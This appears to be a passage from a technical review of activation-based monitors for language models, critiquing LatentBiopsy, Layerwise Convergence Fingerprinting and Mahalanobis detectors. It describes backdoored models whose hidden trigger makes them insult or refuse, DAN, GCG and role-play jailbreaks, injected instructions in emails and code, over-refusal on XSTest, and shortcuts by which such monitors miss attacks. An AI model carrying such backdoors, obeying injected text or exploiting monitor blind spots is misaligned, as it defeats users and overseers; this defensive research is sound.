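The weighting did little harm within a single model. On BeaverTails, where the probe sorted prompts by whether the model's reply was safe, the anchor-based probe had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary single-layer probe. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 0.875 and 0.886. When Bakker and Louizos chose a probe trained on another model, using only labels from other models, the AUROCs fell to 0.864 and 0.836. Differences in norm profiles could explain part of the loss, because they make the same formula emphasize different depths in each model. Rescaling each layer before joining the layers would test this.

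Fitting each layer separately avoids the problem. *HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be truthful by training a probe on standardized activations at each layer and averaging the probes' scores. Each score estimates log-odds and does not depend on the size of the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues build their simplest probes similarly, training one logistic regression per layer and averaging those with a training loss below 0.6, which excludes layers that separate the examples poorly.

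### How published analyses handle layer scale

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used the unprotected design. They recorded the last token's vector for 1,000 texts at 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B, stacked all the vectors, subtracted a single overall mean and applied PCA. The texts traced similar curves through the plot. They also measured the raw distance between successive vectors, ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖. It rose most steeply in the last third of the model, which they described as acceleration. Scaling alone would produce such a rise, since a layer that only multiplies the stream by g moves it a distance of (g − 1)‖h‖. But their cosine measurements showed that successive vectors became more similar in direction with depth, so the stream was turning less at each step while covering more distance.

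A smooth curve in a PCA plot isn't strong evidence of structured computation either. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) cautions that PCA of trajectories needs careful interpretation. Even a random walk in a high-dimensional space produces smooth curves, and the residual stream, like a random walk, is a running sum. Fernando and Guitchounts found better evidence by moving the stream to new positions and letting the model continue. After changes in the middle layers, the stream tended to return toward its normal path.

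In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of pooled PCA to study why models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. Their tool, FlowLens, stacks vectors from all layers and subtracts one global mean. In the Llama model they measured, the average norm rose from 9.26 to 941.86, and the plotted points lined up in order of depth. They treat this ordering as a discovery about how models build representations, but norm growth would be enough to produce much of it.

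Liu, Zhou and colleagues also found that harmful prompts moved exponentially further from their layer's average with depth, and suggested that safety training spreads such prompts apart. Liang and colleagues made the same inference from the distance between two averages. But the norm grew exponentially over the same layers, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues note in the same passage, so the distances would have grown even without safety training. Dividing the distances by the norm and comparing the results with those from a model without safety training would be a fairer test.

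Their practical result does not depend on this reading. Adding a term based on principal components to the training objective raised a small Llama model's score on XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, from 0.51 to 0.86. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The abstract says the term penalizes the concentration of variance in a few components, but the formula rewards it.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, 2025) scaled every vector to length 1 before pooling layers from GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, because the larger norms of later layers otherwise hid all other variation. They also left out the first token, and the layers still appeared in order. Averaging over texts or token positions before plotting made this order easier to see, but the result confirms that direction also differs between layers, as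 in the illustration with means 10 degrees apart. Scaling to unit length therefore only partly protects against differences between layers.

Of the pooled analyses, *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) has the most protection against norms that grow with depth. It follows the average path of 25,268 vocabulary items through Pythia-160M. To correct for that growth, Quemy subtracted each layer's mean and divided by that layer's radius before running PCA to find a common set of directions for all layers. The 16 components kept held 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at the embedding, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. Even with the layers' sizes equalized, the shared directions fit some layers much better than others, and they could miss a behavioral signal in the early layers altogether.

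Clustering each layer separately avoids pooling across layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on the tokens of one long mathematical prompt at every layer of Llama and Qwen models. They compared each layer's groups with those of the first layer using normalized mutual information, which depends only on which tokens share a group. Multiplying a whole layer by g changes neither the groups nor the score. Agreement with the first layer dropped sharply around layers 13 to 18 in Llama and 20 to 25 in Qwen. They also disabled one layer at a time. Apart from some layers at the very start and end of the network, the layers whose disabling most reduced mathematical accuracy were in the same ranges.

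With this design, the activation vectors of tokens in the same layer still differ in length, and k-means is sensitive to those differences. Nepal and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction dominates the variance even without the first token, so some of the clusters may reflect which tokens have massive activations. Repeating the clustering on unit-length vectors would show how much of the drop remains.

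## LatentBiopsy: detecting harmful prompts by angle

LatentBiopsy, which Llorente-Saguer published in March 2026, scores only the direction of each activation, which avoids the effects of vector length both within a layer and between layers. It learns from 200 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, then flags any prompt whose activation lies at an unusual angle. On six small Qwen models, it separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.964. In a follow-up study in April, however, Llorente-Saguer found that a closely related score ranked prompts only slightly better than chance.

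### How the score works

LatentBiopsy reads the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, at one chosen layer. PCA on the 200 safe prompts gives PC1, a unit vector v. The angle between v and a prompt's activation x is

θ(x) = arccos(v·x / ‖x‖)

and runs from 0 to π (about 3.14) radians. LatentBiopsy then fits a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ to the angles of safe prompts, and scores a new prompt by

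s(x) = −log p(θ) = (θ − μ₀)²/(2σ²) + constant

A prompt is therefore more suspicious the further its angle lies from the safe average, in either direction.

Multiplying x by 10 leaves θ unchanged, so norm growth cannot directly affect a new prompt's score. The norm can still influence the choice of v, because PCA runs on the raw vectors. In a case like Gemma 3's, PCA would return the direction along which the norm varies.

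Using angles also does not remove anisotropy. Suppose a prompt's vector has a component of 4 along v and a remainder of length 10 at right angles to it, giving an angle of 1.19 radians. If one rogue coordinate, also at right angles to v, then takes the value 30 because the prompt ends in a full stop, the component along v is still 4 but the angle rises to about 1.45. The full stop is unrelated to harm, yet it shifts the angle by 0.25 radians, nearly one standard deviation of the safe prompts' angles in half of the models tested.

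The score also depends partly on how a prompt relates to any offset that all prompts share, not only on how it differs from other prompts. PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, so v describes how safe prompts differ from one another, but the angle formula measures x from the origin, which keeps the offset. The published angles fit this combination. Safe prompts averaged about 1.17 in one model family and between 1.76 and 1.90 in the other. If PCA had kept the offset, v would point roughly along the average vector, and most safe prompts in an anisotropic space would have angles close to 0 or π. If both steps had removed the offset, the safe angles would normally center near π/2, or 1.57.

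### Results on six models

The six models are the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Abliteration removes the direction that makes a model refuse requests. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the ordinary ones from Alpaca. The table gives average angles in radians, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts with aggressive wording | AUROC, harmful against ordinary |
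|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 base | 1.161 (0.272) | 1.811 (0.034) | 1.094 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5 instruct | 1.178 (0.267) | 1.801 (0.030) | 1.104 | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5 abliterated | 1.175 (0.267) | 1.802 (0.031) | 1.104 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 1.819 (0.188) | 1.357 (0.034) | 1.821 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 1.764 (0.183) | 1.316 (0.035) | 1.777 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5 abliterated | 1.904 (0.250) | 1.301 (0.052) | 1.962 | 0.937 |

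The aggressively worded prompts came from XSTest. In all six models, LatentBiopsy ranked every harmful prompt above all of them, for an AUROC of 1.000.

PC1 was not essential to these results. Replacing it with the average safe vector, a cosine baseline, gave AUROCs of about 0.914 to 0.919 for Qwen3.5 and 0.941 to 0.951 for Qwen2.5, slightly better than PC1 in two of the six models. Using more than one principal component lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063. With a Euclidean baseline, based on the L2 norm, harmful prompts scored higher than ordinary ones at some layers and lower at others. A norm-based detector would therefore need labelled examples to establish whether high or low scores indicate harm at each layer.

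Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the same prompts that produced the reported AUROCs, which biases the AUROCs upward. Out of 24 layers, the chosen one was layer 20 in five models and layer 10 in the abliterated Qwen2.5. The bias is probably small, since several neighboring late layers behaved almost identically. The April study removed this bias by choosing layers on a separate set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

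LatentBiopsy's AUROCs on the abliterated models were within 0.005 of those on the instruction-tuned models. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that a model represents harmful intent separately from refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports that conclusion more directly, with causal evidence for two distinct directions. It also reports that a model may represent an instruction internally as harmless and still refuse it. LatentBiopsy's result is weaker evidence because removing refusals would also leave intact any superficial difference between AdvBench and Alpaca.

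### The arbitrary sign of a principal component

Harmful prompts had larger angles than ordinary ones in Qwen3.5 but smaller angles in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer calls these opposite "ring orientations" and suggests that training data or architecture may be responsible, but leaves the cause open.

A simpler possibility, which Llorente-Saguer does not discuss, is that the order of the angles differs between the two families because the sign of v is arbitrary. PCA finds the line along which the data vary most, and v and −v describe that line equally well. Reversing v changes the sign of every cosine, so each angle θ becomes π − θ. In Qwen3.5 base, this would change the harmful average from 1.81 to 1.33 and the ordinary average from 1.16 to 1.98, compared with 1.36 and 1.82 in Qwen2.5 base. Harmful prompts would then have the smaller angles in both families.

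PCA software often fixes the sign by a rule, such as making the largest entry positive. The rule makes the output repeatable but gives the sign no meaning. It would also explain why the three versions of each model agree, since closely related models should have similar principal components, and the rule would usually give those components the same sign.

A useful convention is to choose the sign that puts the average angle of ordinary prompts below π/2. The harmful averages are then 1.80 to 1.81 in Qwen3.5 and 1.78 to 1.84 in Qwen2.5, all above the ordinary ones. Calling positions "opposite" is therefore meaningful only after the sign is fixed. This doesn't show that the two families represent harm in the same way, and the gaps between harmful and ordinary prompts still differ, at about 0.65 and 0.46 radians in the base models.

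Reversing v does not affect the detector itself. It turns θ into π − θ and μ₀ into π − μ₀, so θ − μ₀ changes sign and its square stays the same. The symmetric score is therefore a sensible precaution for any detector based on a principal component, whatever the architecture.

### A narrow band of harmful prompts

The angles of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer considers AdvBench's shared template the most likely explanation. The benchmark is repetitive. All of its first 100 prompts are commands, about 40 contain "how to", and five are requests for help breaking into government databases.

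Punctuation may also contribute, since AdvBench prompts end in full stops and few Alpaca prompts do. If the last token of every harmful prompt were a full stop, the vectors LatentBiopsy reads there would be similar regardless of the prompts' content. Copies of AdvBench seem to differ, however, as at least one public copy has no final full stops. A detector that reads the last token can separate two collections by any consistent difference in how their prompts end, so it hardly matters which collection has the full stops.

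The perfect score against XSTest has a similar weakness. XSTest consists mostly of questions, such as how to kill a Python process, while AdvBench consists of commands. The AUROC was already 1.000 with the smallest reference sets, of 10 to 20 safe prompts, which Llorente-Saguer reads as a sign that the two kinds of prompt occupy well-separated regions. That may be so, but the difference in grammar could also explain the separation. Distinguishing XSTest's safe questions from the unsafe counterparts it also contains would be a much harder test.

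Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found a comparable shortcut in a detector for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. The detector used the geometry of a conversation's path through an embedding space, but its near-perfect performance came largely from including the number of turns as a feature. A smaller but consistent geometric signal remained without that feature.

Repeating a measurement on new samples from the same collections does not reveal this kind of problem. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that the projection of the last token's vector onto a learned harm direction rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. The method divides each vector by its length, so norm growth cannot cause this rise, although it could cause the one in CLUE's distance curve. The harm directions were stable, with cosines above 0.97 between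 random splits of the data, but a template shared by a whole collection would appear in every split and give equally stable directions.

The narrow band also limits LatentBiopsy's practical usefulness. In Qwen3.5 base, the AUROC of 0.964 means that a random ordinary prompt scores higher than a random harmful one 3.6% of the time. Because the harmful prompts all have nearly the same score, roughly 3.6% of ordinary prompts must score higher than almost all of them. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts would probably miss most of the harmful ones. In the model with the lowest AUROC, roughly 6.3% of ordinary prompts must score higher than almost all the harmful ones.

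### A second test of the safe-only score

In April, Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and added two more collections of harmful prompts. An angle score fitted only to safe prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.606 and, in every model, caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. LatentBiopsy had exceeded an AUROC of 0.93 in the two Qwen families. The added prompts do not explain the drop, because the six Qwen models scored between 0.546 and 0.643 on AdvBench against Alpaca alone.

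The April study used the average safe vector as the reference direction and described this as LatentBiopsy's original method, although in the March results it is a baseline distinct from PC1. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the average vector did nearly as well as PC1 in March. A bigger change was that the April study summarized each prompt by taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, instead of using the last token. It also stripped final punctuation, which most affects detectors that use the last token.

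These changes leave two explanations open. The last token may carry information about intent that max-pooling obscures, or the method may have been detecting how the prompts ended. Running LatentBiopsy on the last token with and without final punctuation would help distinguish them.

Max-pooling adds a confound because the maximum over a longer prompt tends to be higher. The study's random baseline suggests that a confound like this was present. A single random direction reached an average AUROC of 0.641, close to PC1's 0.665. The study reversed any score with an AUROC below 0.5, which raises the average, but with 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, a score unrelated to the label should still average only about 0.51. The two groups must therefore differ along directions with enough variance for a random projection to detect. Prompt length is a plausible cause, though the study did not test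 it.

### Angles between probe directions

Training with labels restored most of the performance. Llorente-Saguer used 100 examples of each class to train one direction that separates the classes by angle, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.962. The difference-of-means direction reached 0.975, and the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average. Llorente-Saguer interprets the trained direction as a second geometric form in which models encode harm.

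Apart from where training started, the angle-based probe differs from a trained projection mainly in that it divides by length. The arccosine falls as its argument rises, so ranking prompts by their angle to w is the same as ranking them by −w·x/‖x‖. For ranking, an angle score is therefore a linear probe on vectors of unit length.

This difference may explain a puzzling result in Qwen2.5. The projection methods had AUROCs of about 0.97 in the first two layers, fell below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, and recovered to 0.96 in the last three layers. The angle method stayed above 0.95 in the layers where the projection methods dropped. Llorente-Saguer suggests that the middle layers store meaning in a more distributed code. Massive activations are another possible explanation, because they typically appear in early layers and disappear near the end, and one direction holds nearly all the variance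 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Fitting the difference of means to unit-length vectors would test this with little compute.

Anisotropy also makes the 73-degree gap hard to interpret. If every unit-length activation has nearly the same component along a shared direction m̂, adding k·m̂ to a probe w adds nearly the same amount to every score:

(w + k·m̂)·x̂ = w·x̂ + k·(m̂·x̂) ≈ w·x̂ + constant

The ranking barely changes, but the probe's direction can change a lot. If w is a unit vector at right angles to m̂, then k = 3.3 turns it by 73 degrees. In the Llama models, by contrast, a tiny turn had a large effect. Their trained angle directions lay, on average, within 2.8 degrees of the average safe vector, yet they gave AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.989, compared with 0.517 to 0.557 for the average safe vector itself. In an anisotropic space, the angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether they detect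 the same thing.

### The effect of token choice

A further experiment gives better evidence that a harm direction depends on how researchers extract it. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared the difference of means at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt with directions from max-pooled activations. When the max-pooled direction also came from chat-formatted prompts, the two were about 73 degrees apart on average. Llorente-Saguer calls such directions nearly orthogonal, but their cosine of about 0.3 is roughly ten times the typical magnitude for two random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

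Besides measuring the angle, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The AUROC for last-token activations fell by 0.28 on average, and in the Llama model it fell from 0.999 to 0.601. For max-pooled activations, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02, so the max-pooled probes depended little on the last-token direction.

The large fall at the last token is less informative. Once the vector μ₊ − μ₋ is gone, the two classes have the same average in the training data along every remaining direction:

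w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 0 for every w at right angles to μ₊ − μ₋

A linear probe then has little left to use, even if many features originally distinguished the classes. The fall therefore does not show that the model stores harmful intent in a single direction. The max-pooled result avoids this problem because 89% to 99% of the difference between the class averages remained after the removal.

A monitor that applies a published harm direction should therefore use the same layer, tokens and prompt format as the original study. The model version can matter too. In Gemma 3, applying the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model lowered the AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.922, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75% to 17.5%. For this reason, Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting detection at a low false-positive rate alongside AUROC.

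The mix of harmless prompts also affects that figure. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. WildGuard, another such classifier, caught at least 97.5% in every combination. However, the dedicated classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while reading a direction from a model that was already running added about 4 milliseconds.

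## Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting: scoring each layer on its own scale

LatentBiopsy needs only 200 harmless prompts, but it uses a single layer that someone has to choose. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) also learns from 200 harmless examples, but it combines all layers after putting each on its own scale. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) proposes LCF as a single detector for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The scaling handles norm growth well. The larger problem is that it cannot distinguish a harmful input from a harmless one that differs from the calibration data.

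### The algorithm

LCF reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each layer l, it takes what that layer added:

δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

From the 200 clean examples, it estimates the mean μ(l) and standard deviation σ(l) of every coordinate of δ(l). A new input then gets one score per layer,

s(l) = ‖(δ(l) − μ(l)) / σ(l)‖

where the division is coordinate by coordinate. LCF standardizes this score in turn, using its mean m(l) and standard deviation t(l) over the clean examples:

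z(l) = (s(l) − m(l)) / t(l)

With L layers, an input has a profile z of L numbers. The final score measures how far this profile lies from the clean average z̄,

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

where P is the inverse of an estimated L × L covariance matrix. LCF blocks the input if D exceeds a threshold that about 90% of the clean examples stay below. To set the threshold, it scores each clean example with a covariance estimated from the other 199, because an example that helped to fit the covariance would look too normal.

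Subtracting adjacent layers removes what the stream already contained, so a massive activation that passes unchanged through the middle layers cancels there and appears only in the layers that write or erase it. The subtraction does not remove norm growth, because in a model like GPT-2 XL the updates lengthen along with the stream, but dividing by σ(l) does. If every vector in a layer became g times as long, δ, μ and σ would grow by a factor of g and s(l) would stay the same. The division also stops a rogue dimension from dominating the score, although it does not remove a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

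Scoring each layer on its own scale also preserves differences in update length between inputs at the same layer. A prompt that produces unusually long updates therefore gets high scores, whatever the reason for their length. But length is probably not the whole signal, because when Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3, including norms, layer differences separated triggered from clean inputs best on average.

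### Why the layer scores need their own scale

Standardizing again in the layer-score step corrects mainly for differences in anisotropy, because norm growth no longer affects s(l). Over the clean examples, the average of s(l)² is close to the number of coordinates in every layer, so a typical score is about 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. But the spread of the scores can differ greatly between layers. The standard deviation of s(l) would be about 0.7 if the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, and about 14 if ten equally strong directions accounted for all the variation.

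In an invented example, two layers have uncorrelated clean scores, with a standard deviation of 1 in the early layer and 10 in the late one. Input A scores 5 above the clean mean in the early layer and 10 above it in the late layer. Input B scores at the mean in the early layer and 20 above it in the late layer. A is therefore 5 standard deviations above the mean in the early layer and 1 above it in the late layer, which is extreme. B is at the mean in the early layer and 2 standard deviations above it in the late layer, which is only mildly unusual.

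| How the layers combine | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw differences | 15 | 20 |
| Exact covariance, with or without the layer-score step | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Shrunken covariance, without the layer-score step | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Shrunken covariance, with the layer-score step | 5.1 | 2.0 |

The raw sum ranks the two inputs the wrong way round. An exact covariance corrects this by itself, because it already divides by each layer's variance. LCF, however, uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

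(1 − a)·S + a·v·I

Here v is the average variance over the layers, and the method chooses a from the data. In the example, v is 50.5 without the layer-score step. Even slight shrinkage, with a = 0.1, then raises the early layer's variance from 1 to 5.95, which hides most of what made A unusual. With the layer-score step, both variances are already 1, so shrinkage does not change them. Min and colleagues report no test of LCF without this step, so the step's effect in practice is unknown.

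*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares distances to a benign and a malicious region at each of eight layers and averages the results, but it describes no step that puts the layers on a common scale. Without such a step, a layer where this comparison varies widely can dominate the average.

Min and colleagues write that a signal spread over several layers produces a high D even if no single layer stands out, but the covariance also means that this holds only if the signal breaks the usual pattern between layers. With a correlation of 0.8 between two layers, the profile (2, −2) has D = 6.3 and (2, 2) has D = 2.1, whereas both would have D = 2.8 if the layers were uncorrelated. If ordinary prompts tend to raise all the scores together, LCF largely discounts an attack that does the same.

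### Why 200 examples are too few for a full covariance

The full Mahalanobis distance would handle a dominant direction wherever it lies. For a vector x with mean μ and covariance matrix C, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)) = √(Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ)

where cᵢ is the component of x − μ along the i-th principal component and λᵢ is the variance there. Each direction counts relative to its own normal variation.

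For vectors of 4,096 coordinates, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two hundred examples can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,897 is exactly zero. Almost every new input has some component in those directions, and the formula divides that component by zero. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant ε to every variance, but then every direction without data gets the weight 1/ε, which the researcher chose rather than estimated from the examples.

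LCF avoids this by ignoring correlations within a layer and estimating only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. It uses a full covariance matrix only across layers. For 32 layers, this matrix has 528 distinct entries, and 200 examples are enough to estimate them roughly. Even if the layer scores were uncorrelated with variance 1, the estimated variances along their principal components would range from about 0.36 to 1.96. Shrinkage pulls these estimates closer together.

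### Detection and false positives

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the backdoor tests, they fine-tuned each model 14 times so that a hidden trigger made it insult the user or refuse to help. The triggers included a nonsense word, a fixed phrase and a particular writing style. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded with LCF running, and the average AUROC of s(l) alone in the first, middle and last third of the layers.

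| Model | Attacks that succeeded | False positives | AUROC, first third | AUROC, middle third | AUROC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% (4.2%) | 12.5% | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% (1.3%) | 15.7% | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 |

The figures in brackets exclude one fine-tuned Llama and one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, both of which misbehaved even without the trigger. About 77% of attacks on those two succeeded. Excluding them makes sense in a study of hidden backdoors, but a company using someone else's model would not know to exclude it.

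All four false-positive rates exceed the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but a systematic cause seems more likely, because random variation should also push some averages below the target. As they describe the procedure, the leave-one-out step re-estimates only the covariance, while the coordinate means and standard deviations come from all 200 examples. Those examples would then look slightly more normal than new clean ones, and the threshold would be too low. They report no detection rates at a stricter target such as 1%.

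Min and colleagues tested jailbreak detection on the original models, without backdoors. LCF detected 92% to 100% of "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to act as an AI without restrictions. It detected 65.5% to 99% of prompts with an optimized gibberish suffix (an attack called GCG) and 62% to 100% of softer role-play prompts. False positives ranged from 13% to 22%.

In a control test on harmful requests without any jailbreak, LCF flagged 27% on Llama-3, 61% on Gemma-2, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Much of the jailbreak detection on the three smaller models therefore seems to come from the jailbreaks' unusual wording. The paper doesn't test harmless prompts with unusual wording, such as harmless role-play or a harmless question with a gibberish suffix, which would show how often LCF flags a prompt for its wording alone.

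### Different threats at different depths

Min and colleagues claim that jailbreaks show up most strongly in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in the later half of the network. Their scores support this claim better than raw distances supported the similar claim for CLUE. Norm growth does not affect AUROC, so it cannot explain the rise from 0.518 to 0.955 in Gemma-2. Reading each layer's update instead of the whole residual stream also helps, because a signal written to the stream in layer 5 could remain visible in every later layer. Later layers may still react to that signal, so a high AUROC at layer 30 does not mean the signal began there.

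The comparison between threats is weaker. For jailbreaks and injections, Min and colleagues located the signal by the largest shifts in z(l), not by AUROC, and the size of these shifts depends on how much clean scores vary in each layer. If every prompt ends with the same chat-template token, the first layers will vary little at that position, so even a slight effect of unusual text will produce a large z(l). Also, only the backdoor tests used fine-tuned models.

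The layers affected by different types of attack also overlap. For injected text instructions, the three most affected layers were mostly or entirely late ones in four of the eight combinations of model and task. In Llama-3, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the middle third for 7 of the 14 versions and in the first third for 3. The depth of the signal therefore varies too much to identify the type of attack.

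This variability is the main argument for reading all layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version of LCF that read only the third-from-last layer let 14.2% of backdoor attacks succeed, compared with 0.9% for the full method. On the other three models, the two success rates differed by less than two percentage points, and the single-layer version had slightly fewer false positives on all four models. Combining layers can also mask a strong signal from one layer. For one Llama-3 backdoor, 30% of attacks got past the full method, compared with only 0.5% for the single-layer version.

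### The length check and the calibration data

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model has to process. Min and colleagues tested LCF on 100 email tasks and 100 coding questions, each in a clean version, a version with an inserted text instruction and a version with inserted malicious code. LCF caught every text instruction on all four models. It also caught all the malicious code in the email tasks. In the coding questions, where code is normal, it caught 43% of it on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

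Injected prompts are longer than their clean partners, so length could explain the result. Min and colleagues correlated the increase in length with the increase in D across pairs of clean and text-injected prompts. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and task, ranging from −0.67 to −0.17. Adjusting for length made the effect of an injection about 1.5 to 5 times as large.

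This rules out the explanation that the score simply rises with the amount of added text. It does not show that the added text had to be an attack to raise the score, because no pair compared a clean prompt with one containing extra harmless text. The check also did not cover backdoors or jailbreaks. In the published examples, each injection follows a bracketed label that marks an assistant instruction, and the clean versions have no such label. LCF may be partly responding to the label, though the weak result for code on Llama-3 suggests that the label alone is not always enough.

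For these tests, Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on clean prompts of the same kind, such as 80 emails for the email task. When they calibrated it on general instructions instead, it did not transfer to emails or coding questions, though they give no figures. A company using LCF would need clean examples of every kind of task it handles, and a new kind of harmless request could trigger many false alarms.

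Matching the calibration data does not always help. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LCF predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.475 to 0.580, even though its calibration data came from the same set.

### Mahalanobis distance with far more data

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, a study from ETH Zurich, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) had enough examples to test the full Mahalanobis distance. They collected about 206,000 activations from safe responses for each of six models and used 80% of them for fitting. They tested the detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks.

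Chen and colleagues also developed a more elaborate detector, which sorts safe activations into clusters and uses a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each activation from the features typical of its cluster. Unsafe activations should have larger reconstruction errors. They compared two ways to measure this error: its length after whitening, and a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each cluster. The table gives AUROCs for both measures and for a single Mahalanobis distance on the original activations.

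| Model | Mahalanobis, original activations | Mahalanobis per cluster, ε = 0.0001 | Mahalanobis per cluster, best ε | Whitened length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.602 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.426 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.576 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.691 | 0.879 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.904 |

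With about 165,000 examples, a single covariance works about as well as the more elaborate method on most models. Splitting the same data into clusters leaves too few examples for each covariance, and with a small ε the AUROC falls close to chance on several models. Even with the best ε, clustering did at least slightly worse than the whitened length on all six models.

The two scores are closely related, because the length of a whitened vector is a Mahalanobis distance under the covariance used for whitening. The comparison is therefore mainly between using a separate covariance for each cluster and using a simpler, more stable correction. It may not be entirely fair, because the per-cluster figures come from single runs on partly trained detectors, while the whitened figures are averages over five full runs.

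Activation scale may also have affected the choice of ε. Typical activation size differed by a factor of up to 34 between models, so variances could differ by a factor of more than 1,100. GPT-oss has the largest activations. If its rebuilding errors are similarly large, even the highest ε tried, 1.0, would have been a very weak correction, which would explain why the AUROC on GPT-oss never exceeded 0.577. Setting ε as a fraction of the average variance would avoid this problem.

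The single Mahalanobis distance missed many unsafe cases despite its good AUROC. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught between 26% and 64% of them, depending on the model, whereas a supervised linear probe caught 88% to 96%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a simpler version of their detector, which uses distance to the nearest cluster center, flags unfamiliar harmless data. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the examples in two harmless collections it had not seen. The 5% average was misleading even for familiar data, because the rate varied widely between clusters. On Llama 3, the threshold flagged nothing in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, but more than half of the safe examples in 7 others.

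The AUROC on this harder test ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. Rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised it to at least 0.962. However, most of the unsafe examples fell into different clusters from most of the new harmless ones, so the correction could work largely by learning which clusters belong to which data source. It might not work on a third harmless collection.

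### Failures on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on a subtler kind of misbehavior. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to separate the two kinds of prompt on harder questions with new names.

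The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC on arithmetic was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On Llama, it was 0.494 for questions about city populations and 0.528 for judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule in both cases. On three other Llama tasks with results near or below chance, the model had not properly learned the rule, so there was little to detect.

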